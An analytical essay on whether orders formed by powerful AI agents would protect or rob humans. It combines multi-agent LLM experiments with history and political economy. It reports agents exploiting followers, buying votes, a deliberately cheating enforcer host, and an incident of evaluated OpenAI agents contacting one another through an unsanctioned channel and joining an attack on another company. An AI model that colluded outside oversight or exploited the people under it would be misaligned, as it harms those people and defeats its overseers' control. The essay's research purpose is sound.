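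A leader gains *d* per round from each follower it exploits. Members are locked in for *L* rounds, the game continues after each round with probability *δ*, and an exploited follower then leaves with probability *α*. The leader does better to treat everyone fairly if

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *αKδ*^*L* / [*d*(1 − *δ*^*L*)].

With *d* at 0.4, *L* at 5, *δ* at 0.99 and *α* at 1, a leader gains about 1.96 by exploiting one follower until the next chance to leave. When that follower leaves, the leader's share of the running cost rises for the rest of the game. The leader's total loss is about 2.26 in a group of seven, which exceeds the gain, but only 1.70 in a group of eight and 0.11 in a single group of all 30 agents. Exploitation is therefore unprofitable only in groups of seven or fewer, so keeping 30 agents in accountable groups requires at least five leaders.

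The limit depends heavily on how often followers can leave. Leaders would remain accountable in groups of up to 16 if followers could leave after every round, but only in groups of up to three if they had to wait 20 rounds. The limit also assumes that each follower leaves alone and is not replaced. Merchants in medieval guilds made leaving more effective by doing it together.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations with 30 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, each lasting 20 periods of five rounds. Five simulations began with one agent in charge of all the others, and five began with every agent alone. Several groups of three to seven agents coexisted in 117 of the 200 periods, 55 in the simulations that began with one leader and 62 in those that began with none. This polycentric order was unstable. Groups grew to as many as 14 agents, leaders exploited them, followers left, and new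 groups formed.

Followers gained little from having several leaders to choose from. After the first period, leaders exploited followers 52.9% of the time in the simulations with a centralised start and 42.2% of the time in the others. Leaders took 104.4% of the gains from cooperation in the first case and 91.9% in the second. Because leaders took more than the whole gain in the simulations with a centralised start, followers there ended up worse off than if they had stayed alone.

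The ability to leave has sometimes given weaker people leverage over human rulers, but here departures rarely hurt leaders enough to give followers that leverage. Every exploited follower left at the first opportunity, but leaders could attract replacements. The rules also often allowed former followers to return, whereas the theory assumes that departures are permanent. If AIs could replace departed followers with new copies, the threat of leaving would be even weaker.

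The researchers also gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same decisions as Luna. Both were almost always willing to lead, but Sol began exploiting additional followers in 41.8% of 1,988 matched decisions, compared with 31.8% for Luna. When only Sol chose to exploit, Luna's explanations mostly mentioned the lasting disadvantage of losing followers, while Sol's mostly mentioned that others would replace them. Other followers often did replace them in these simulations.

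This evidence is too limited to conclude that larger models make worse rulers, because the instructions told every agent to maximise its own payoff and Sol judged only situations that Luna's choices had created. In a society of Sol agents, followers might expect exploitation and refuse to return. The models' written explanations also may not reveal what caused their decisions.

### Managers who face elections

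Voting checked leaders no better than leaving did in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, by Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026). Five agents each received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to pay into a common pool. The pool grew by 60%, and the agents then divided it equally. A manager could spend tokens to reward or punish the others, and in most of the experiments the group elected the manager every five rounds.

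The manager helped most in groups of different models. With a manager, agents in these groups contributed something in 99% to 100% of decisions. Without one, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in every group that included Qwen, a model that contributed nothing when it played silently with copies of itself.

The benefit of a manager is less clear in groups of a single model. Grok contributed 16% of the time without a manager and 100% with one, but the groups with managers could also talk. In a separate test, communication without a manager raised Grok's rate to 95%.

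Groups made up of a single model kept their first elected manager through all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48. The challengers split the opposing votes. Seyedin and colleagues take this as a sign of entrenched power, but groups that were already cooperating almost fully may have seen no reason to change. When the manager's job carried a salary, the number of models that privately offered favours for votes rose from two to five out of six, which is clearer evidence of a problem. The two sides kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end. Agents could not leave their group, so the study did not test whether the threat of exit would change how voters or managers behaved.

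### Penalties and a dishonest host

Hyland-Wood and colleagues used their rebuilt town to compare punishing an offence with blocking it beforehand. They filled it with ten Grok agents because the Grok town had been violent, and they made crime profitable. In one study, any agent could report an offence from anywhere, and the offender received a penalty as soon as the report was proved. Offenders typically broke the rules again within one simulated hour.

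This finding rests mostly on one agent, whose profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict" and which received 54 of the 57 penalties. The penalties were also too small. By the researchers' rough calculation, an agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven, but agents reported only about a third of offences. Even if every report led to a penalty, the expected loss was only about 69 points, less than the 80 gained. The penalty would have had to exceed about 240 points to remove the net gain.

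The other nine agents, which had no orders to cause trouble, committed 11 offences when a signed record could prove every true report, and 28 when proof depended on witnesses. Deterrence may have had some effect on them, though their prompts also told them how certain proof was. Fines had a much clearer effect on the AI firms that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied, where an automatic monitor detected violations and nobody had to complain. Complaining was risky in the town, where offenders committed 32 offences against agents who had made reports. Software that refused forbidden actions worked better than either kind of proof, stopping all 341 attempts over 18 runs.

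The last study divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation host the town. The host checked every action, kept the only record and judged all complaints. When the host was honest, no agent committed an offence. The researchers then programmed it to cheat. It allowed 71 offences by one of its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 false reports that its agents made against innocent agents. Of the 71 offences, 39 were against the host's own agents.

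Agents in the other two organisations made 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. No agent proposed removing anyone from the dishonest organisation. Each run lasted only two simulated days, so more time might have changed this. Still, the result is a warning for any weaker party that expects an unfair enforcer's other subjects to rise against it.

In another version, each organisation kept and checked its own copy of the record, and an action took effect only if all the other organisations accepted it. The same cheating then led to no offences and no false convictions. Even a weak group with its own copy and the right to reject actions would therefore have some protection, provided that the strong could not act outside the record. Without that copy and that right, a group would have to rely on others to check the record on its behalf.

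Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind this record, and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it. They registered their plans in advance, reported every run and published their data, which reduces the risk of bias. But the agents had no way to attack the protocol, and although the same rule would have let the dishonest organisation block the others' legitimate actions, it never tried to.

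### What a decisive experiment would need

Most of the agents' motives in these experiments came from their prompts. The traders in Ng and Shen's market, for example, were told they had "no obligation to cooperate". An agent can follow such an instruction well without having any lasting goal of its own, and it loses nothing outside the game if its character dies. Agents have also coordinated outside games. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation made contact through an unsanctioned channel, and most of the agents active on it joined an attack on another company. A decisive experiment would use agents whose goals came from training and lasted from one task to the next, and would put them in a sealed environment with resources they could use to pursue those goals.

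The agents should also run on different models. Anthropic found that copies of one model often make the same choice at the same time. In one test, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of a project the same name, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all the agents defected together. Ten copies of one model might agree on a ruler, or fail to, for reasons that would not apply to real rivals.

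Researchers would also need many more runs. In the first of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' studies, three runs under identical rules produced between 0 and 33 offences. If weaker agents kept their property in 50% of societies without an enforcer and 70% of societies with one, researchers would need about 90 of each to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran five societies from each starting point.

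No experiment described here included a weaker group that the others could rob and exclude from the protection of their rules. Customers are the closest equivalent. When Anthropic let three to eight AI sellers talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a private channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny. The sellers had created an order at their customers' expense, but customers can often refuse to buy. A group whose land or computers the agents wanted might not be able to refuse.

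Researchers could add weaker agents that own something valuable, have no vote and cannot punish anyone. The written rules would recognise their property from the start, as human law does today. The strong agents would be able to build an enforcer in only half of the societies. Comparing how much the weaker agents kept in each half would show whether the chance to build an enforcer helped or hurt them.

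How strong agents react when one of them first robs a weaker agent would be especially informative. If Hanson and Assadi are right, the others should trust the robber less, or even side with the victim, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, they should go on dealing with the robber as before. Researchers could test Grace's fear that a clear line between strong and weak agents makes it easier to exclude humans by making that line obvious in some societies and blurred in others. They could also vary whether the strong agents need the weaker ones' work, and whether the weaker ones can leave, report offences or check the enforcer's records.

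## What happened to groups left out of orders made by the strong

Until researchers run such experiments, the evidence on whether the strong can safely rob a weaker group comes from theory and history. Hanson and Assadi expect AIs to leave humans alone partly because each AI would fear being next. *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2007) helps show when that fear makes sense. It models a society where nobody can make binding political promises. Each member has some amount of power, and a ruling coalition decides who gets what. To last, the coalition must be strong enough to defeat any challenger and must be *self-enforcing*, meaning no smaller group inside it can expel the rest without then being split itself.

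### When robbing the weak is safe

Suppose a group can expel everyone else if it has more than half of all the power present, and whoever remains shares the resources in proportion to power. Three AIs have 3, 4 and 5 units of power, and humans have 0.5. If all four share resources worth 100, humans get 4. If the AIs expel humans, their shares rise from 24, 32 and 40 to 25, 33.3 and 41.7.

The robbery would stop there. The AIs with 4 and 5 units could expel the third, but the AI with 5 would then have more than half of the remaining 9 units and could expel its partner. The partner can foresee this, so it refuses. Every other pair has the same problem, and no AI can defeat the other two alone. Humans cannot save themselves by siding with two of the AIs, because their 0.5 units are too little to restrain the stronger AI in any pair.

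The result is different if there are only two AIs, with 4 and 5 units of power. Without humans, the stronger AI would expel the weaker one. If humans have at least 1 unit, the stronger AI has at most half of the total. The weaker AI is safe as long as humans stay, so it will not help to expel them. If humans have less than 1 unit, the stronger AI can expel both. Humans therefore need at least as much power as the gap between the two AIs. If the AIs had 4.9 and 5 units, humans would need only 0.1.

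With a little more power, humans could even help expel the strongest AI. If they had 1.5 units in the example with three AIs, they could join the AIs with 3 and 4 units to expel the AI with 5, and no smaller group among the winners would be stable.

The fear of being next is therefore justified in some groups of AIs and not in others. Even where it is justified, it protects humans only if a threatened AI needs human power to protect itself. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when members have nearly equal power and a majority wins, only coalitions of certain sizes can rule: one, three, seven, fifteen and so on. Among five nearly equal AIs, three could expel the other two along with humans. Those two would have been right to worry, but defending humans would not have saved them.

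These examples assume that everyone knows how strong the others are and that strength doesn't change. Suppose the AI with 5 units later grew to 7.2 while the AIs with 3 and 4 stayed the same. If the three AIs had already expelled humans, the largest would hold more than half of the remaining 14.2 units and could expel the other two. If humans were still there with 0.5, it would hold just under half and could not. AIs that expected to grow at different speeds might therefore keep humans as insurance, as long as human power did not shrink too much.

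Expelled members also cannot fight back in these examples, whereas Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, list mass protests and revolutions among the threats to dictators, alongside palace coups and the collapse of a ruler's own coalition. The examples also leave out the harm Assadi stresses most, that people stop working and investing once property looks unsafe. Historical cases can show whether robbing outsiders has had that effect among the robbers.

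### Fourteen states in Berlin

From 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885, representatives of twelve European states, the Ottoman Empire and the United States met in Berlin. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*, they wanted to agree on trade along the Congo and Niger rivers and on rules for claiming African territory, so they could avoid violent conflict with one another. They consulted no African representatives.

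The *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885* gave its signatories several protections against each other. A state that took land on the African coast had to notify the others so they could make any claims of their own. In a serious dispute over the Congo region, signatories had to try mediation before going to war. They also promised to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes", but the treaty gave Africans no way to complain if they broke that promise. In a side agreement, the powers recognised the Congo Free State as the private property of King Leopold II of Belgium. Leopold's agents later collected rubber through forced labour, hostage-taking and killing.

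The conference drew few borders. *Endogenous Colonial Borders* (Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, 2024) examines 107 African borders and finds that the median border first appeared in 1891 and took its final form in 1908. To claim land without fighting one another, European powers relied on treaties with African rulers. When other Europeans recognised a treaty, they accepted the signing power's claim to everything the ruler governed. British agents signed about one such treaty a year between 1808 and 1883, then 59 a year over the next decade.

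African rulers had some influence on where the borders were drawn. Paine and colleagues find that historical frontiers, mostly those of African states, directly affected 62% of the borders. But Europeans respected the rulers' title to territory mainly because it helped them settle which European power would take that territory over. AIs could use human property deeds in the same way. An AI that got someone to sign over a power station could show the deed to its rivals, who might honour it without asking how the AI got the signature.

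The Berlin powers had no authority above them, yet they mostly avoided fighting one another over Africa for a generation. Signing the treaty did not guarantee safety, however. Italy invaded Libya in 1911 and took it from the Ottoman Empire, another signatory. After the First World War, other signatories divided Germany's African colonies. But these losses are weak evidence that robbing Africans put Europeans at risk, since the Ottoman Empire had been losing land for much longer and Germany had lost a war that began in Europe.

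Africans bore most of the harm from the borders Europeans drew across their continent. In *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa*, Michalopoulos and Papaioannou (2016) compared ethnic homelands split by national borders with those that lie within one country. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Are colonial-era borders drawn by Europeans holding Africa back?* (2016), borders split the homelands of 28% of groups. Between 1997 and 2013, split homelands had about 57% more incidents of political violence than the others, an effect similar in size to that of having oil. Members of split groups also faced more discrimination from governments and tended to have lower living standards.

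Michalopoulos and Papaioannou found that homelands split by borders were similar to those left whole in most respects, apart from land area and bodies of water, which suggests that the borders caused the difference in violence. Paine and colleagues doubt that borders fell at random, because Europeans tended to keep established African states whole and divide areas that had none. Some of the later violence may therefore reflect older political differences. But the states that partitioned Africa bore little of this violence, so it would not have deterred them.

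### An enforcer that served slaveholders

American slaveholders had a shared enforcer in the federal government, which had authority over every state. The Constitution denied freedom to anyone "held to Service or Labour in one State" who escaped to another. Baker's *Fugitive Slave Act of 1850* traces the 1850 act to this clause. Under the act, federal commissioners ruled on slaveholders' claims without a jury, and the accused could not testify. A commissioner earned $10 for sending someone into slavery and $5 for letting them go. Anyone who helped a fugitive risked six months in prison.

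Slaveholders put a high value on this help. Lennon (2016) estimates in *Slave Escape, Prices, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850* that the act raised slave prices in the northern slave states by up to 35% relative to those farther south. Escape was easiest near the free states, so owners there gained the most from a stronger enforcer. *Fugitive Slave Act*, a paper on the law's purpose, similarly disputes the standard view that the law was mainly symbolic. By making slaveholders' claims more secure, the government solved a real problem among the states and made the people they enslaved worse off.

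The act also endangered people who were legally free. In June 1853, the Missouri slaveholder Pleasant Ellington went to Indianapolis to claim John Freeman, insisting that he was a man called Sam who had escaped in 1836. Freeman spent about two months in jail before he proved that he was free (Wingert, 2023, *Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence in Federalism, 1850–1860*).

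White northerners had little reason to fear enslavement, yet many resisted the act. Northern states presumed that Black residents were free, and Dickinson College's *After 1850* notes that most northerners considered state laws protecting personal liberty legitimate despite their racial prejudice. Baker observes that Congress passed the act to ease tension between North and South, but it increased that tension. Slaveholders lost confidence that the federal government would protect their claims. Eleven states then tried to leave the Union and lost the civil war that followed. Slavery ended throughout the country, and nearly all slaveholders lost their claims without compensation.

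The constitutional arrangement that protected slavery in the United States lasted more than seventy years, so a majority can keep robbing a minority for a long time without losing its own rights. The arrangement collapsed mainly because free states and slave states disagreed over whether slavery should spread to new territories, and because slaveholders kept demanding help from people who gained little by giving it. White people's fear of being enslaved next was not the main reason.

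An order among AIs could come under similar strain if some AIs had to help others control human workers or recover stolen property. This strain would matter much less if AIs took everything at once and had no use for human labour, because they would have little left to enforce.

### Guilds and their outsiders

Many European guilds kept out Jews, migrants, most women and people who could not afford the entry fee. These outsiders often lived in the same towns as guild members and obeyed the same rulers. Rulers enforced the guilds' privileges in return for taxes and loans. The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie argues that guilds mostly enriched their members and the rulers who backed them, at the expense of customers and outsiders. Other historians, notably S. R. Epstein, thought craft guilds did more good, especially by training apprentices.

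Excluding people did not generally make members' rights insecure. Many guilds lasted for centuries, until governments abolished them in the late 18th and 19th centuries. Courts and rulers protected guild members, and everyone could tell members from outsiders.

People outside the guilds usually kept their belongings but lost the chance to earn more in protected trades. If AIs treated humans similarly, it would be most dangerous for the people without savings whom Hanson worried about.

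### Conquerors who left property in place

Assadi thinks people often exaggerate how much conquerors take. The British did not confiscate all property in India, where some royal houses older than British rule kept their lands until 1948. The Mongols and the conquistadors did not seize everything either. Assadi thinks conquerors took more when the gap in sophistication between the two sides was larger.

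These cases show that a conquered people can keep much of its property. But most of these conquerors needed local people to farm, mine and pay taxes, and they often needed local rulers to organise the work. AIs might not need humans for either role. And if conquerors take more as the gap in power widens, humans facing AIs far more capable than any human empire might keep less than these peoples did.

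Assadi also considers the removal of the Cherokee from their lands in the 1830s. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to give up hunting for more intensive farming, so that the United States could take most of their land without harming them. Assadi says this worked well for the Cherokee until Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with them and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. He blames racism and the government having too few police to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. He considers the removal a mistake because it made other tribes less willing to take American offers seriously and worsened later wars.

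Even if Assadi is right about those costs, they are not evidence that the robbery endangered order among white Americans. The distrust came from other Native peoples, who were also outside that order. Georgia gave much of the Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery without making their own titles insecure. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia defied the ruling and Jackson did not enforce it.

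The settlers present a different danger. A government may want to keep its agreement with a weaker party but be unable to restrain its own people. Similarly, the most powerful AIs might see good reasons to honour an agreement with humans while lesser AIs broke it. A shared enforcer could then help humans, if it were willing to punish AIs for breaking the agreement.

Assadi's clearest example of a robbery that benefited the robbers is the British colonisation of Tasmania. He argues that Tasmanians had lost nearly all their technology during about 12,000 years of isolation, and that the colonists found no authorities to negotiate with. The colonists killed many Tasmanians in a war and removed the survivors to a penal settlement.

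Negotiation was more feasible than that account suggests. In the early 1830s the colonial government's envoy, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded many of the survivors to leave their land, and historians generally think the government broke the promises he made. Most of those it sent to Flinders Island died there, though many people in Tasmania today descend from Aboriginal survivors. Assadi points out that AIs will be able to communicate with humans, but communication did not protect Aboriginal Tasmanians from colonists who had little reason to keep their word.

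### A church without an army

Sometimes the strong have promised one another to spare people who cannot fight. In the late 10th century, bishops in what is now France began a movement called the Peace of God. At councils, they banned stealing peasants' livestock and attacking churches or unarmed clergy. They urged fighting men to swear oaths of peace, often in front of holy relics, and threatened offenders with expulsion from the Church.

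Historians disagree about how much this achieved. Councils repeated the bans many times, which suggests that many lords ignored them. Dominique Barthélemy doubts that public justice suddenly collapsed, which is one traditional explanation for why bishops stepped in. Church leaders also had much to gain from a ban on robbing churches, which owned a great deal of land.

Some oaths limited what lords could do to each other's peasants but let each lord keep seizing goods from peasants on his own land. AIs could make a similar deal in which each agreed not to harm humans in another's territory.

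The peace was also hard to enforce. The archbishop of Bourges organised a militia to punish lords who broke it, but a local lord's forces crushed the militia in 1038. Otherwise, bishops relied heavily on fighting men's fear for their souls or their reputations. If training gave AIs values that worked similarly, those values might restrain them even when they could rob humans safely. But humans' safety would then depend on successful training rather than on the order among AIs.

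### How to tell which case AIs resemble

Exclusion sometimes reaches people who thought they were safe. Assadi's example is Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. Niemöller turned against the regime when it began to target Christians with recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. The regime decided who belonged to the excluded group and could widen the definition.

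A slaveholder could accuse John Freeman of belonging to the excluded group, and Freeman had to prove otherwise from jail. White Americans had little reason to expect the same accusation, just as Georgia's lottery winners had little reason to expect to be treated like the Cherokee. The strong could rob outsiders more safely when it was easy to see who counted as an outsider and hard to change who did.

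Human property might be hard to separate from AI property, even if humans and AIs seem easy to tell apart. Some companies could have both human and AI owners, some AIs might hold assets for people, and digital copies of human minds could count as either human or AI. If a shared enforcer could decide these cases as it liked, an AI with human partners would have reason to fear being left out next. That risk would be much smaller if ownership records were clear and the enforcer could not redefine who counted as human.

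Prices would give an early sign of what AIs expected. Lennon could estimate how the 1850 act affected slaveholders because it raised the prices of enslaved people more in some places than in others. If humans and AIs both owned property, researchers could make a similar comparison after an AI robbed a human and went unpunished. If human-owned data centres then lost 40% of their value while identical AI-owned ones lost nothing, AIs would evidently expect further robberies to affect only humans, and the fear that Hanson and Assadi rely on would not protect people. If both kinds lost 40%, AIs would have a strong reason to punish the robber.

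Researchers could also test the coalition theory by giving agents the power levels in the earlier examples. In a group with power levels of 3, 4, 5 and 0.5, the strong agents should expel the weakest and then stop. In a group with levels of 4, 5 and 1, the agent with 4 should defend the weakest to protect itself. If the strong agents spared the weakest in both trials, the reason might be their values or a shared respect for its property. If the agent with 4 helped expel the weakest, humans could not count on a threatened AI to recognise that it needed them.

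## Whether subjects fare better under one enforcer than under rivals

Even if AIs let humans live under their order, they could take most of what humans produce. How much they take might depend on whether humans answer to one enforcer or to several competing powers.

Mancur Olson thought that subjects do better under one enforcer than under rivals. His 1993 paper *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* describes Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but also used his army to suppress roving bandits. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them continually and the bandits soon moved on. Olson's explanation is that a ruler who expects to stay earns more when his subjects have a reason to keep working.

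### What a secure ruler takes

Suppose a population would produce 100 if nobody taxed it, and produces less as taxes rise:

output = 100 × (1 − tax rate).

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's income | What subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A secure ruler takes half of an output of 50. Roving bandits who take everything leave people no reason to produce, so the bandits and their victims both end up with nothing. But a selfish ruler would still refuse to cut the rate from 50% to 40%, because the ruler would lose 1, even though subjects would gain 11.

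The same ruler would pay for some projects that help everyone, because it collects half of any extra output. Olson calls this an *encompassing interest*. A flood wall that cost 10 and added 30 to output would bring in 15 in tax, so the ruler would build it. If the wall added only 15, society would still gain from it, but the ruler wouldn't build it because it would bring in only 7.5 in tax.

If two rulers tax the same people and neither cares about the other's income, each does best by taking a third of output. Output then falls to about 33, and subjects keep 11 instead of the 25 they would keep under a single ruler. Rivals with separate territories would each take half, as a single ruler would, but if people could move freely, rulers might have to lower taxes to keep them.

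A ruling group takes less if its own earnings are taxed at the rate it sets. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) prove that a self-interested majority with market incomes takes less from others than an autocrat does. In the example above, a group that earned a third of all output would do best with a tax of 25%, and a group that earned half would not tax others for its own benefit. AIs that did most of the world's work might therefore keep taxes low, but this would not protect humans if the AIs could set a separate rate for them.

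### When the motive for restraint fails

The 50% rate depends on how strongly output responds to tax. Suppose people still produced 50 when the ruler took everything, perhaps because they were afraid to stop or because their machines did most of the work. If output fell in a straight line from 100 to 50 as the tax rose, the ruler would do best by taking everything.

The subjects' output must also matter to the ruler. Olson observes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile. Humans whose work AIs no longer needed would be in the same position.

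A ruler must also expect to stay in power. If a workshop is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last five years gains 50 by taxing it but 100 by seizing it. Olson thinks this is why subjects had good reason to wish their king a long life and could benefit from a dynasty, since a king who cares about his heirs looks further ahead. An AI could outlast any dynasty, but one that expected a newer model to replace it in six months would have a short horizon unless it cared what its successor would inherit.

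A ruler that never died would also have a drawback for its subjects. According to Olson, autocrats usually fall for reasons other than their people's suffering, such as a succession crisis. An AI that needed no successor might keep taking half forever.

Rulers may also want something other than revenue. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats a settled ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, which does not fit Stalin or Mao. Olson called the assumption of pure self-interest a caricature, but thought his results would probably hold under more realistic assumptions. It is harder to believe that they would hold for an AI, whose goals might have nothing to do with a productive population.

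Even a ruler that wants revenue may prefer its subjects to be poor. *When is a State Predatory?* (Robinson, 2001) models a government whose public investment would raise output but also help people outside the ruling group compete for power. The government tends to invest too little when power is very valuable and the country is rich in natural resources. An enforcer that controlled most of the world's computing power and electricity would be in a similar position. It might forbid humans to build capable AIs of their own even if those AIs would increase its tax income.

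### When a ruler is worse than anarchy

Olson compares a settled ruler with bandits who take nearly everything, but real bandits may take less. For example, they might catch only three producers in ten and take everything from those three. If people respond to this risk as they would to a 30% tax, they produce 70 and keep 49, almost twice what they keep under the secure ruler. In this example, subjects gain from having a ruler only if bandits would otherwise take more than half.

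Moselle and Polak (2001), in *A Model of a Predatory State*, show that a state whose rulers tax for their own benefit can leave both output and popular welfare lower than under anarchy or organised banditry. An earlier version of the paper reaches a similarly pessimistic result for a long-lived king. In Grossman's *Make us a king*, by contrast, a king who serves only a ruling elite still makes everyone better off, including the would-be predators, if predators are effective enough. The two models are compatible because much depends on how bad life is without a ruler.

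Public works can also make subjects worse off. Suppose a ruler has too few collectors to take more than 30% of output. A new road raises output by a fifth at every tax rate, but it also lets collectors reach everyone, so the rate rises to 50%. The higher tax reduces output from 70 to 60 despite the road, and subjects keep 30 instead of 49. An AI enforcer might similarly give every human an excellent free assistant and use it to learn how much each person could pay.

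Moselle and Polak find that a weak state, still in transition from banditry, can be bad for its people, and that it is especially bad when it is corrupt and makes side deals with bandits. Its people then pay for protection and are robbed anyway. An AI enforcer might make similar deals with powerful AIs that it could not easily punish.

### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Theory does not settle the comparison, but armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo provide a test. The central government has lost direct control of large areas there, and militias, foreign-linked groups and army units acting for themselves have all plundered villages or settled there to tax them. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) uses a yearly history of 239 villages and 411 mines. Surveyors spent a week in each village, interviewing households and checking their answers against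 the accounts of local history specialists.

The study compares coltan and gold. A miner may dig up to 50 kilograms of coltan in a day, and porters carry it out in large, visible bags. A day's gold weighs at most about ten grams, so miners can easily hide it. In 2000, the announcement of Sony's PlayStation 2, which used coltan, set off a rush that pushed coltan's price from $90 to $590 a kilogram. The price collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006, as investors looked for a safe place to put their money.

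The coltan boom first brought more fighting. In 2000, the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with about 25 in gold areas. Armed groups then took sole control of coltan mines, taxed the ore on its way out and protected the miners. When the price of gold rose, they settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their income. They sold permits to work in the mines, taxed food markets and set up tax offices.

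High coltan prices led armed groups to dismantle the tax offices and courts they had run in villages. A group that could tax ore at the mine had less reason to govern the people nearby. An AI enforcer that could get all the revenue it wanted by taxing data centres might have equally little reason to provide humans with courts or public services.

Some rulers left households better off. Sánchez de la Sierra measures welfare with an index of cattle purchases, weddings and migration into a village. Militia control raised the index by 0.24 standard deviations, and control by an army unit raised it by 0.32. Groups with foreign ties brought no clear gain, although they often protected the mines they taxed.

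Armed groups may have chosen villages that were already doing well. Sánchez de la Sierra therefore also uses a 2003 peace agreement that made several groups withdraw. By that estimate, militia rule raised welfare by 0.71 standard deviations, while rule by the main foreign-linked group again had no clear effect.

In Sánchez de la Sierra's model, people gain more from a ruler who cares about them. But among militias, mainly the regional ones brought gains, and households considered those legitimate in only 20% of the periods when they ruled. That is hardly more than the 17% for foreign-linked groups. Households considered village militias legitimate 75% of the time, but these militias brought no clear gain, perhaps because they were too weak to protect anyone. A sympathetic enforcer may therefore be of little use to humans if stronger AIs can ignore it.

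### What happened when a ruler lost its future

*On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) used the same village histories to test Olson's claim about time horizons. It studied the FDLR, an armed group formed by former Rwandan soldiers and militia members who had taken part in the 1994 genocide. By 2009 the group controlled nearly all of a chiefdom the size of Rhode Island. In 2007 and 2008, it took an average of $500 a year from each village there in poll taxes and $83 through pillage.

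In March 2009, 30,000 Congolese and UN soldiers began an operation that made it impossible for the FDLR to keep taxing most of these villages. The group survived, retreated to a nearby forest and returned to steal food, livestock and household goods. Its pillaging of the villages it had taxed rose by 350%, but did not change elsewhere. One former member of an armed group told the researchers that fighters who know they are about to lose a village "make sure to steal as much as possible".

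The FDLR had only weak ties to the Congolese population, so it probably hadn't held back out of kindness. Henn and colleagues also ruled out revenge and spillover from fighting with the army as explanations for the attacks. They conclude that armed groups refrain from plunder if, and only if, they can count on future taxes. Evidence from one group in 18 villages is too narrow to support that general a claim, but it is good evidence that a ruler who has been collecting taxes can return to plunder when it expects to have less time to collect them.

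It also shows why people can be worse off in a contested territory than under a brutal ruler. The army was strong enough to stop the FDLR from governing but not to protect the villages itself. In a later version of the study, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues report that plunder did not rise when the government negotiated with rebels instead, but that negotiation damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form. Humans who could weaken an AI enforcer but not replace its protection could face the same choice between fighting it and negotiating with it.

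### One prison gang in São Paulo and another in Los Angeles

Criminal gangs offer evidence from cities with working governments. The First Capital Command (PCC, from its Portuguese name) began in the prisons of São Paulo state and came to dominate the wholesale drug trade in the city of São Paulo. It banned killings it had not authorised and held its own trials. The city's homicide rate fell from almost 50 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 10 in 2013, and many people partly credited the PCC.

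Biderman, De Mello and colleagues (2018), in *Pax Monopolista and Crime*, tested this in 510 favelas, the city's poor informal settlements. They dated the PCC's arrival in each favela by the first call to an anonymous crime hotline that named the group, then compared police reports before and after. Violent crime, which included homicides, assaults and threats, fell by 8% to 11%. Property crime did not change noticeably.

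An effect of that size could explain only a small part of the city's fall in homicide, which began before the PCC spread. It is also uncertain when the PCC arrived in each favela. In May 2006 the PCC launched a wave of attacks on police and other security forces, and within two months the share of the 510 favelas with a recorded PCC presence jumped from 46% to 74%. Some callers may have started naming the group because it was in the news.

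The PCC made money by requiring each street dealer to buy a fixed amount of drugs from it and by selling weak drugs at the normal price. It did not directly tax drug sales, so dealers could keep what they earned from selling more. Dealers could not easily escape the PCC by leaving a favela, because they expected to go to prison eventually, and the PCC could punish them there.

The Mexican Mafia has similar power over street gangs in Los Angeles because it dominates Hispanic inmates in the county's jails. Drawing on indictments and other legal documents, the economist David Skarbek argued in 2011 that its ability to tax dealers gave it a reason to enforce their deals, protect their property and settle their disputes. His argument is close to Olson's theory, but these documents are better evidence of how the system worked than of how much violence it prevented.

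Taxing dealers also created new reasons for violence. The Mexican Mafia had to punish people who didn't pay, sometimes by authorising a gang war against them, and impostors could pose as its collectors. Biderman and colleagues guess that its system was more violent than the PCC's but less violent than Rio de Janeiro's, where three large gangs often fought over territory. If they are right, a single enforcer reduces violence more when it does not have to collect taxes by force.

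### Hundreds of small rulers in Medellín

Medellín, in Colombia, has about 350 small gangs called combos. Each typically controls a few blocks and has a monopoly on drug sales there. Many also stop fights, punish thieves and collect debts. For *Gang rule*, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024) interviewed members of 79 criminal groups and surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses in 2019. In about a third of low- and middle-income neighbourhoods, people said the combo responded to disputes and disorder more often than the state did.

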